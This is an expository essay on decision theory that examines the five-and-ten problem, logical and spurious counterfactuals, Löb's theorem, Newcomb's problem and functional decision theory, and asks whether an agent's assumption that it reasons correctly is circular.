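# Assuming that an agent reasons correctly when asking what it would have done, and when the assumption is circular

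## Why an agent that knows how it decides has trouble comparing its options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) ought to choose between its options. In most versions, the agent should work out what would happen if it took each option, then take the one that has the best result. It takes only one option, so its answers about the others concern things that never happen. Philosophers call these answers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different.

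An agent that cares only about money must choose between a 5 dollar bill and a 10 dollar bill. It should take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this "five-and-ten problem" in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, because self-knowledge is the only hard part of it. They write it as two short programs, an agent that returns 5 or 10 and a universe that pays out whatever number the agent returned. Seen from outside, the universe is a function that takes the agent as its input. If the agent is a program that returns 5, the payout is 5, and if it is a program that returns 10, the payout is 10. Both cases are consistent, and anyone looking from outside can see that the second is better.

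An outsider can compare different programs in the agent's place, but the agent is one particular program trying to compare different outputs of itself. Suppose that it is deterministic, has read its own source code (the program that fixes what it does on every input), and reasons well enough to work out what that code returns. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, which makes it unclear what the actions it "could have taken" even are. If the code returns 10, then "the agent takes the 5" is false in the way that "7 times 8 is 54" is false, so one of the two outputs the agent is trying to compare doesn't exist.

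In a comment reproduced under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier online version of the same material, Konstantin Surkov objected that people take the 10 without this difficulty. Demski replied that a person who knows they will take the 10 may well have absurd beliefs about the alternative, for instance that they would have to be blind to pick up the 5. These beliefs do no harm, because the 10 still looks better. But an agent could instead take the 5, know that it takes the 5, and have absurd beliefs about the 10, in which case nothing in its reasoning would correct the mistake. Demski thinks it is hard for a human to end up in this position and much easier for a formal reasoner.

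Another commenter, Shmi, wondered why an agent that already knows what it will do should consider doing anything else. Vladimir Nesov answered that reading one's own code is worthwhile only if the result can affect the decision. An agent that uses the result needs a response ready for each possible result, and all but one of those results will turn out to have been impossible. So the agent has to reason about impossible cases before it knows which ones they are.

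### The robot that learns its own code

*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (Taylor, 2020) describes the problem as it appears after the choice. A robot studies physics and learns that it is a robot with source code "A". It believes that it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had made before choosing, and A necessarily returns X. But the robot remembers that it could have done Y, and it wants to stay consistent with its past self, so it looks for a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does Y. In that world A would have to return Y on the same observations, but A is a fixed computation that returns X on them.

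The robot seems to need a logical counterfactual, which supposes that a fixed computation returned a value other than the one it returns. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "If the robot had been painted red, it would have been easier to find", describes a world that differs from ours but contains no contradiction. A world in which A returns Y does contain a contradiction, because anyone in it can run A and get X.

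In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose that A returns Y. Then "A returns Y, or the robot wins a million dollars" is also true. But the computation shows that A does not return Y, so the second half must be true, and the robot wins a million dollars. The same two steps prove that the robot loses a million dollars. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It makes the robot's question useless for choosing an action, because every answer to "what would have happened?" can be proved.

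Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that always outputs Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A procedure that ranks outputs by what can be proved to follow from them may name Med as the best choice, even though High pays the most. The program provably never outputs Med, so any statement of the form "if it outputs Med, then X" is provable, including the statement that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3.

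Taylor concludes that we should drop logical counterfactuals. She argues that nobody has produced a good account of them and that in a sense nobody could, because reasoning inside an incoherent world eventually reaches the contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein want an account but admit they have little of one. They are not sure it means anything to ask which laws of logic would be broken if a program were to output something it does not in fact output, or what would happen to all the other programs.

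### What "if" can mean

Perhaps the trouble comes from misreading "if." In a discussion under her post, Taylor distinguishes two readings using sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't do it, someone else did," given that Kennedy was shot. The counterfactual, "If Oswald hadn't done it, someone else would have," is a much stronger claim that is plausible only if there was a conspiracy.

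A third and weaker reading is the material conditional, on which "if P then Q" means only "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. For an agent that takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get nothing" are both true. Conditionals that are true only because the agent doesn't take the option are called spurious counterfactuals. An agent that acts on a proof of one can make it true by its own choice.

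The best-known theory of counterfactuals, which begins with Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, doesn't solve this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarises the analysis, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in the nearest possible world where P holds. If P holds in no possible world, the analysis counts the conditional as true. For an agent that knows its code, every untaken option is a P of that kind, so all the conditionals about it are true, as they were on the material reading. Demski and Garrabrant conclude more generally that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

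### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The two standard decision theories give different answers to what happens "if" an agent does something. Under evidential decision theory an agent takes the option with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world and *u* for how much the agent values the outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a and s)

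P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act, which probability theory defines as P(s and a) divided by P(a). If an agent is certain that it won't take the 5, that act has probability zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. The agent can avoid this by being slightly unsure what it will do, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that this doesn't solve the problem. A breakdown may be the most likely way for an agent to act out of character, and conditioning on the act then makes a breakdown likely too.

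Under causal decision theory an agent takes the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In a letter to David Lewis in 1972, Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, where "a > s" stands for "if the agent were to do a, s would obtain":

EU(a) = Σ P(a > s) × u(a and s)

Judea Pearl's causal graphs offer another way to do the calculation. The agent models the world as a network of causes, cuts the links leading into the node for its own action, sets that node's value directly, and sees what changes downstream. This gives the right answer in five-and-ten, but it avoids the contradiction by leaving out the fact that the action is the output of a program. Soares and Fallenstein object that a sufficiently accurate model has no node for the action, only transistors or neurons, and that no one has said in general where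 to cut.

The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

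| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. Evidential decision theory therefore favours one box. The causal theorist answers that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × q dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever q is.

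Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this odd problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can accept that it would be rational to cultivate, beforehand, a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake. The underlying disagreement is about whether an agent who imagines taking both boxes should keep the prediction fixed or let it change with the choice.

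If the predictor runs the agent's own code, the causal calculation includes logically impossible cases. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical deterministic programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the causal calculation values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so each defects. But this calculation includes cases in which two copies of one program return different outputs, which is impossible. Many causal theorists still accept defection. Soares and Fallenstein would rather suppose that the algorithm's output changes everywhere it runs. Both programs would then cooperate, but this supposition requires a logical counterfactual.

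They also distinguish choosing an act from choosing a policy, which is a function from each thing an agent might observe to what it does. The robot's policy covers what it does if it reads that its code is "A" and what it does if it reads that its code is "B", even though it may never read the latter. Source code is different from policy, since each program carries out only one policy, but very different programs can carry out the same one.

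### A theorem about proof

An agent that knows its code can reason about what it will go on to prove, and here a result in mathematical logic defeats most people's intuitions. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Can the system prove it? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it can, and proved something more general. Löb's theorem: if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it proves P. With □ for "it is provable that", the version that the system can prove about itself reads

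□(□P → P) → □P

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P, though one would expect a sound system to prove this for every P, as a modest statement of confidence in its own proofs.

Löb constructs a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". If the system proves L, it can also prove that L is provable, and the two together give P. So if L is provable, P is provable. Löb then adds the hypothesis that if P is provable, then P. It follows that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. The system has therefore proved L, and with it P.

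### What to hold fixed

In an argument with Demski under her post, Taylor considers an agent that believes it is maximising some quantity and faces a turning where left clearly scores higher. If the agent supposes that it turns right, it might conclude that right maximises the quantity after all, that it is maximising something else, or that it isn't maximising anything. It has to give up some belief, and the theories differ over which beliefs an agent should hold fixed while it supposes an option.

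The agent could assume that its own reasoning is correct, whichever option it takes. Under this assumption of correct reasoning, supposing "I take the 5" no longer suggests blindness or a broken circuit, because the agent would be taking the 5 as a result of reasoning correctly. This is close to the first of Taylor's three possibilities, which she finds the strangest. Much depends on the norm, the standard by which reasoning counts as correct. The norm could be, for example, logical soundness, maximising expected utility on the evidence, or picking the option that is in fact best.

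The agent could instead hold everything fixed except its code, and suppose that if it had turned right, it would have been running a different program. Taylor prefers a version of this view in which the code depends on the whole policy.

An answer that assumes less holds fixed only the agent's current beliefs. Taylor calls this view counterfactual nonrealism, and held it until shortly before she wrote about it. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened. Several options remain open, as far as the agent can tell, until it works out what it will do.

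All three assume that the agent's beliefs stay fixed while it compares its options. But an agent that notices it is leaning towards the 5 has learned something that may change which option looks best. Philosophers including Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells have tried to account for this by letting the agent reconsider partway through, once it knows what it would otherwise have done. Soares and Fallenstein judge the results largely unsatisfactory so far, for both the evidential and the causal theory.

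## The case for supposing that the agent reasons correctly

An agent that makes the assumption of correct reasoning asks the same thing about every option *a*: what is the world like if correct reasoning, applied to this problem, returns *a*? It then takes the option with the best answer. Write R for correct reasoning and D for the problem, including everything the agent knows about its situation:

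V(a) = the expected utility of the world in which R(D) = a and the agent does a

The agent holds fixed both D and the fact that it does whatever R returns, and varies only what R returns. In five-and-ten, the universe pays out 5 if correct reasoning returns 5, and 10 if it returns 10, so the agent takes the 10. Neither case involves blindness or broken circuits.

Even if we assume that the agent reasons correctly, "correct reasoning returns 5" is still a logical counterfactual that involves a contradiction, because correct reasoning returns 10 here. The assumption only determines which part of its self-knowledge the agent keeps when it supposes something impossible.

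No single author defends the whole position. A defender has to put the case together from a comment about chess, a decision theory with an admitted gap, and an essay in epistemology, none of which was written for this purpose.

### What counts as correct

The weakest norm is sound inference, which means valid steps from true premises. If an agent takes the 5 and all its inferences were sound, it reached that choice without believing anything false. But rules of inference govern only beliefs, so an agent could soundly conclude that 10 is more than 5 and take the 5 anyway.

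The norm of maximising expected utility on the evidence does connect belief to action. Under this norm, supposing "I take the 5" means supposing that the 5 has the highest expected utility given what the agent knows. The norm of picking the option that is in fact best is even more demanding, because the agent's evidence no longer matters.

The last two norms conflict whenever evidence misleads. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum discusses Bernard Williams's example of someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. The best option is to leave the glass alone, but on the evidence, drinking it may well have the highest expected utility. The drinker can soundly infer only that the glass probably contains gin. Titelbaum holds that what rationality requires of a person depends only on the information available to that person, so on his view the drinker isn't irrational.

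The stronger the norm of reasoning an agent assumes it met, the more it has to suppose along with the act, and some of this may be unwelcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a rational agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would just have been poorer. The paper uses the example against evidential decision theory, but the same problem arises for an agent that supposes it took the $1 after weighing its evidence well. To avoid supposing that the man is there, the agent must hold its evidence fixed at what it actually has, and on that evidence the $100 is plainly better. Under the most demanding norm, an agent that supposes taking any option must also suppose that the option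 is best, which gives rise to the charge of circularity.

### A queen sacrifice

The most persuasive argument for the assumption is a chess analogy that Demski gives in the comments under *Troll Bridge*, his post about a troll that blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. He argues that a player has to work out what follows from a move before calling it insane, and has to do this without presuming insanity. Otherwise the player might avoid the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

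Demski imagines a queen move that forces checkmate in four. A standard two-move combination illustrates the same point more briefly. Black's king is in the corner on h8, boxed in by its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and can move the queen to g8. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to take it, which blocks the king's last exit. White's knight then moves to f7, where no black piece can capture it, giving checkmate. If White overlooks the knight move, White has given up the queen without getting the checkmate that justified it.

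Take some illustrative figures. A quiet move wins 60 per cent of the time. After the queen move, White wins by finding the knight move and loses otherwise. White finds it 99 times in 100 when thinking clearly and 20 times in 100 when muddled, and is 95 per cent confident of thinking clearly today. The queen move then wins with probability

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95

and White should play it. But suppose White reflects that only a muddled player puts a queen where a rook can take it. In the imagined case where the queen goes to g8, White now puts the chance of being muddled at 90 per cent, and the same move wins with probability

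0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

So White plays the quiet move, though nothing on the board has changed. If White always reasons this way, White will play the other kind of move only when muddled, which makes the belief about muddled players true.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem with money. An agent may take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay 1,000 dollars for a hospital check-up. Suppose that she takes the 100 dollars only when a ray strikes her, so that she ends up 900 dollars down whenever she takes it. An evidential reasoner who knows this takes the 1 dollar for fear of cosmic rays. But taking the 100 dollars is a sign of a ray only because this fear makes her take the 1 dollar the rest of the time.

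Another commenter objected to the chess example, arguing that a weak player who has some evidence of a checkmate, but no proof, does well to distrust queen sacrifices. The commenter added that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were poor, should be careful for the rest of the game. Demski agreed with both points and also conceded that it generally makes sense to expect more bad moves after a move that looks dumb. He still held that this expectation makes no sense if the move looks dumb precisely because bad moves would probably follow it. He also said that he didn't endorse the argument as a case for causal decision theory, and that his defences of evidential decision theory could deal with the chess example.

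I think the narrower claim is right, but it doesn't support the full assumption. White found the right move with an ordinary 95 per cent confidence in thinking clearly. Assuming correct reasoning would raise that figure to 100 per cent, and the argument gives no reason to do so. It requires only that White not lower the figure because of the move under consideration.

### Advice, and the agents that follow it

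A decision theory is, among other things, advice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can read the formula for expected utility as advice about which hypothetical cases to consider, or as a procedure that a person could follow exactly and a programmer could build into a machine. Advice to take an option is useful only if the person can act on it. So a coach deciding whether to recommend the queen move should consider what happens when the pupil plays it on purpose, having seen the knight move that comes next. Games in which somebody dropped a queen on g8 by accident are irrelevant, however many there are. An agent that deliberates is advising itself, and can ignore its accidents for the same reason.

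But coaches also adapt to their pupils. If this pupil will panic and forget the knight move, the coach should recommend the quiet move. The argument from advice therefore applies to the choice the advice is about, and extending it to later choices requires a further premise.

A related argument is that we should judge a theory of choice by agents that actually carry it out. Soares and Fallenstein want an exact definition of a procedure that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would define a good decision for practical methods to approximate, and an agent's lapses seem to have no place in that definition. But Soares and Fallenstein also mention an agent that might overheat in an environment where some actions take more computation than others. For that agent, a breakdown is a consequence of choosing one way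 rather than another, so an ideal theory should account for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by imagining three agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona, who have accurate models of their situation and meticulously follow the evidential, causal and functional rules respectively. They remark that if Eve believed she was playing checkers when she was playing chess, her results would be a poor measure of her decision-making skill. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't blame a rule for what happens when an agent fails to follow it.

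One difficulty is that agents can do well by following a rule for silly reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of picking the alphabetically first action, which does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that use this rule. They therefore count only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, though they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, still thinks one-boxers do well by choosing irrationally.

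A more damaging difficulty for the assumption of correct reasoning is that an agent choosing between the 5 and the 10 can't compare its own options from outside. We can compare Eve, Carl and Fiona that way because they are different agents. But we could learn that Fiona's rule earns the most money without learning what Fiona should suppose about the option she is going to reject.

### Functional decision theory

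Fiona follows functional decision theory, so she treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. She imagines the same decision process reaching a different conclusion, rather than a different process.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting the node X to x in one of his causal graphs. Writing V for the payoff, the causal theorist picks the act *a* that maximises

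E(V | do(Act = a))

and the functional theorist picks the one that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The first formula changes a physical act. The second changes the answer to a calculation, along with everything that depends on that answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two working calculators. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona first supposes that her decision function returns "one box". Her body then takes one box, and the predictor almost certainly predicted this and put the million in it. If the function instead returns "two boxes", the opaque box is probably empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box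 and $11,000 for two, the same as the evidential theorist's, so she takes one box.

But Fiona ignores some correlations that the evidential theorist keeps. In the cosmic-ray problem, she supposes that her function returns "take the 100". Whether a ray strikes her doesn't depend on what her function returns, so the risk stays tiny and she takes the 100.

One objection is that Fiona should take both boxes, since she knows that she one-boxes and is therefore nearly certain that the million is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that for her to take both, the function would have had to return "two boxes", and the predictor's model of it would have returned the same. So when she imagines taking both, she imagines a box that is probably empty.

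The assumption of correct reasoning has the same structure, except that Fiona holds fixed that she runs a particular function, whether or not it is a good one. If functional decision theory is the correct theory of choice, then "my function returns two boxes" and "correct reasoning returns two boxes" describe the same case. If it isn't, Fiona is holding fixed a mistaken way of deciding. Anyone who uses this approach to defend the assumption is therefore also committed to the claim that the function is the right one. That claim is contentious. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the rationality community take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

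Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open how to construct the counterfactuals. Pearl explained how to discover causal links from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for links between the outputs of functions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give the agent the graph G as an input, and say that finding it is perhaps the largest problem their theory faces. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of functional decision theory, acknowledges the same unsolved problem, since a full specification of the theory requires non-trivial counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents.

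They consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a mathematician doesn't know which of the two is contradictory, whereas an agent that has worked out what its own code returns knows which of its suppositions are impossible.

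### Can flawless reasoning be wrong about what it requires?

Suppose trusted teachers have persuaded an agent that rational agents take the smaller bill. The agent takes the 5, and its belief about rationality fits their testimony. If this counts as correct reasoning, assuming that the agent reasons correctly rules out much less than it seemed to.

Titelbaum argues that it can't count. His Fixed Point Thesis is that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are always mistakes of rationality. He restricts the thesis to matters that one can know without observation, so if Frank writes a requirement of rationality on a napkin and somebody is misled about what he wrote, their false belief needn't be irrational.

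He starts from the Akratic Principle, which most philosophers accept: no situation rationally permits someone to have an attitude (a belief or an intention) while believing that the situation rationally forbids that attitude. If a situation required attitude A and also permitted the belief that A is forbidden, a flawless state of mind could contain that belief. But this state of mind would violate the Akratic Principle if it also contained A, and would lack something the situation requires if it didn't. So no such situation exists.

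This covers only beliefs about one's own situation that mistake something required for something forbidden. To cover more cases, Titelbaum considers what the rules of rationality would have to be like if evidence could make it rational to hold false beliefs about them. Suppose one rule is to believe whatever one is told, and someone is told that doing so is irrational. If she follows the rule, she ends up with a belief that she considers forbidden. Adding "unless it contradicts this rule" isn't enough, because several rules with such exceptions can still undermine one another.

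Titelbaum discusses Brian Weatherson's proposed counterexample to the Akratic Principle. Frances has brilliant Kantian professors who give her excellent reasons to believe that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that she should both lie and believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that whatever makes the professors worth believing about lying also makes them worth obeying, so her evidence can't support the belief that lying is wrong while also supporting an intention to lie.

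That reply works for a norm based on evidence, but Titelbaum allows that it may not apply to reasons that depend on facts the agent has no access to, such as the petrol in the glass. His argument therefore helps if correct reasoning means maximising expected utility on the evidence, but much less if it means picking the option that is in fact best. The argument also concerns only how to classify mistakes, so an agent could accept all of it and still have good reason to think that it is making a mistake.

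### The pilot who is short of oxygen

In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about the quality of one's own thinking. David Christensen, among others, has argued that it can require people to be less confident in a conclusion even when they reasoned correctly to reach it.

A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airfield. An instrument then warns her that the cabin has been short of oxygen, which can cause errors in arithmetic even when a person feels clear-headed. Her arithmetic is in fact right, but she should still land at a nearer airfield. If she assumes that she is reasoning correctly, however, she will conclude that she has enough fuel and ignore the warning, which is her most important evidence.

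Titelbaum's thesis can be reconciled with this case. Whether the pilot is short of oxygen is an ordinary question of fact, and if the warning gives her reason to trust her calculation less, she makes no mistake about rationality in thinking that it does. The assumption that she reasons correctly can't be defended this way, because it is about her and not about what rationality requires in general.

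Its defender can fall back on what the chess argument did support. An instrument gave the pilot the warning before she imagined choosing either airfield. When she supposes that she flies on, she should keep whatever doubt it gave her, say a one in three chance that her calculation is wrong. She should not also infer that she must be impaired because only an impaired pilot would fly on. Similarly, an agent choosing between the 5 and the 10 can keep its ordinary doubts about its eyesight and its circuits, so long as it doesn't add to them merely because it is imagining taking the 5.

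## When that supposition begs the question

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that a person could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that Harris is honest because Harris says so. Harris may well be honest, but the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts his honesty, because they will also doubt his word.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fallacies puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a fallacy. A critic of the assumption of correct reasoning therefore has to show where it presupposes the conclusion. Supposing a claim isn't circular in itself, because it doesn't assert the claim. Mathematicians, for example, often suppose a claim in order to refute it. But the agent also works out what an option is worth on the supposition that it reasoned correctly, and then uses that value to decide. If "correctly"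 already includes a claim about which option is better, the value includes that claim too.

### Two closed boxes

Suppose one of two closed boxes holds 10 dollars and the other holds 5. The agent's evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the right-hand box holds the 10. That box then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.50 dollars, and the left-hand box has an expected value of 5.50, so the agent should take the right-hand one.

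Now suppose the agent assumes that it chooses correctly, where "correctly" means that it picks the option that is in fact best. Whichever box it considers taking, it concludes that that box holds the 10 dollars. It therefore values both options at 10 dollars and has no reason to prefer either. Its evidence about which box holds the 10 dollars has no effect on the choice, and this would be true even if the evidence made the right box 99.9 per cent likely to hold them.

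An agent that is sure of choosing well can reasonably believe "If I take the left box, it holds the 10," but that belief doesn't help it choose. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* denies more generally that a choice is good merely because it was the right one in every situation where we can imagine making it. The philosopher Keith DeRose has defended the view that ordinary "if" sentences of this kind can guide deliberation. *Deliberationally useless conditionals* responds that some of them mislead a deliberating agent, and that anyone who shares DeRose's view has to explain why those ones are bad guides. In the two-box case, the explanation is that the agent accepts the sentence only because it has already supposed that the left box is the better one.

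A defender could reply that nobody is infallible, and that the agent should assume only that it is good at this. Say that it picks the better box with probability r, whichever box that is. By Bayes' theorem,

P(left holds the 10 | agent takes left) = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r))

and the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 exchanged gives the probability for the right box. The values in dollars are then roughly as follows.

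| r | Left box | Right box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 9.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 7.50 | 9.94 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 9.58 | 9.99 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The right box stays ahead whenever r is less than 1, but the evidence counts for less as r approaches 1, and a small inducement can outweigh it. Suppose someone offers the agent 50 cents to take the left box. On the evidence, the left box is now worth 6.00 dollars and the right box 9.50. An agent that assumes r = 0.99 values the left box at 10.08 dollars and takes it, losing 3.50 dollars in expectation.

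The mistake is in r itself. If r is 0.99, the agent takes the left box 99 per cent of the time when it holds the 10 and only 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't. An agent that can't see into the boxes can't do that. Whatever it does, it must take the left box equally often in both cases, which means that r equals 1 − r, and so r is 0.5. That row of the table has the ordinary values in it. (An agent that always takes the right box does find the 10 nine times in ten. But it succeeds every time when the 10 is on the right and never when it is on the left, so no single r describes it.)

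A higher r would make sense for an agent with more information, such as the report of a witness who has looked into both boxes and is right 99 times in 100 about which one holds the 10. If the witness says "left", the left box is worth 9.58 dollars and the right box only 5.42. If the witness says "right", the right box is worth 9.99 and the left box 5.01. So an agent that compares 9.58 with 9.99 is comparing the left box after one report with the right box after the opposite report. These figures apply only if the agent has such a witness, in which case it should ask before choosing.

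### When the evidence is already in

Suppose instead that "correctly" means maximising expected utility on the evidence. The agent knows its evidence, and on that evidence the right box is worth more, so an agent that maximises will take the right box. The proposition "I maximise, and I take the left box" therefore has probability zero, and the expected utility of the left box conditional on that proposition is 0/0, which is undefined.

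*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* makes the general point that, unless two options tie, knowing that an agent maximises utility is enough to know exactly what it does. According to the post, an outsider can ask "What decision maximises utility?", but an agent that knows its own code faces the question "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" In five-and-ten, an agent that keeps believing it is a maximiser can only take the 10, so there is no decision problem left.

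Strictly speaking, this agent doesn't beg the question, because it never gets a value for the left box. But to discover that taking the left box was impossible, it would first have to work out that the right box is worth more, and by then it would have finished deliberating.

The assumption is still circular if the agent makes it before looking at the evidence. Suppose a sealed note names one of the boxes, each equally likely, and the named box holds the 10 dollars nine times in ten. If the agent supposes that it takes the left box after maximising expected value given the note, it infers that the note names the left box, which is therefore worth 9.50 dollars. By the same reasoning, the right box is also worth 9.50 dollars. Supposing that it takes a box again makes that box look good, though by less than before, and the agent still has to open the note to choose between them.

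*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent forget, or pretend to forget, that it maximises. In five-and-ten it would know only that it follows some strategy that takes the 5 with probability p and the 10 with probability 1 − p. It can compare these strategies without contradiction, and the best of them always takes the 10. According to the post, this has no downside because the agent doesn't need to know whether it is a maximiser. This seems right for five-and-ten, but it works by giving up the assumption of correct reasoning. The agent also has to know which facts about itself it can forget without changing the outcomes, which already requires judging what would happen if it were different.

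Demski suggests another repair in the discussion under *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. He would treat conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has urged, instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent could then have a definite opinion about what happens if it takes the 5, even when it is certain that it won't. Demski claims that a procedure close to evidential decision theory could solve five-and-ten this way. This removes the 0/0, but the ratio tied the agent's opinion about an untaken option to its other beliefs. Without the ratio, something else has to determine whether that opinion is any good.

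Taylor makes a point in the same discussion that shows another way this norm can fail. Formally, a utility function summarises coherent behaviour, so what an agent "really" maximises depends on what it does and may differ from what it thinks its goals are. If "maximises expected utility" means maximising whatever utility function fits the agent's behaviour, then an agent that takes the left box must have wanted the left box more, and taking it was correct. The same reasoning would make taking the right box correct. To avoid this circularity, the agent has to fix what it wants (here, dollars) before it supposes that it takes either box.

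### Only sound inference

If "correctly" means only that the agent makes sound inferences, the assumption isn't circular. The agent can suppose that it took the left box and that all its inferences were sound, because an agent can make sound inferences without acting on them. How well it reasons also has no bearing on which box holds the 10 dollars, so the left box is still worth 5.50 dollars and the right box 9.50.

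Those are the right values, but the agent would have reached them without the assumption, and it still needs a rule for acting on them.

Sound inference matters more when the outcome depends on how the agent reasons. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and unsound logic counts as one. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. If the agent supposes that it crosses and that its logic was sound, the troll leaves the bridge alone, so crossing is the better option. Here the supposition settles the choice without assuming that crossing is best. Whether the agent is entitled to suppose that its logic is sound is a separate question.

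### Tables that confirm themselves

Defenders of the assumption could try to avoid this problem by defining correctness in terms of counterfactuals. On this definition, the agent has a table of what it would get from each option, and the correct choice is the option with the highest entry. But a false table would make a foolish choice correct, so the definition has to specify which table counts. The definition is circular if it specifies the table that a correct reasoner would hold and defines a correct reasoner as one who makes the correct choice.

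Some circular definitions are harmless. "The number that is 3 more than half of itself" is circular, but only 6 satisfies it. "The number that equals its own square" is less useful, because both 0 and 1 satisfy it. These are called the fixed points of squaring, because squaring leaves them unchanged. Whether the circularity in the definition of correct reasoning is harmless depends on how many tables satisfy it.

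In five-and-ten, a table is a pair of values, the first for taking the 5 and the second for taking the 10. The agent acts on the table, receives a payout from the universe, and checks that payout against the entry for the option it took, so it learns nothing about the other entry.

| Table | Agent takes | Payout | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | the 10 | 10 | agrees |
| (5, 0) | the 5 | 5 | agrees |
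| (5, 7) | the 10 | 10 | the 7 was wrong |
| (7, 0) | the 5 | 5 | the 7 was wrong |

Experience refutes the last two tables but not the other two. The agent with the table (5, 0) believes that the 10 would have brought it nothing. It took the best option according to its table, and every prediction it tested came true. The same is true of the agent with the table (5, 10). Experience fails to refute infinitely many such tables, namely any that give the 10 its true value and the 5 a value below 10, or the 5 its true value and the 10 a value below 5.

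The false entry in (5, 0) is a spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals* notes that an agent acting on proofs about itself can reach such an entry by Löb's theorem.

Taking the 10 once would expose the error. But an agent that is certain of the table (5, 0) sees nothing to gain from trying, and if it is also certain that it always acts on its best reasoning, it can't expect to take the 10 by accident either. So firmly assuming that it reasons correctly makes the agent's bad table harder to correct.

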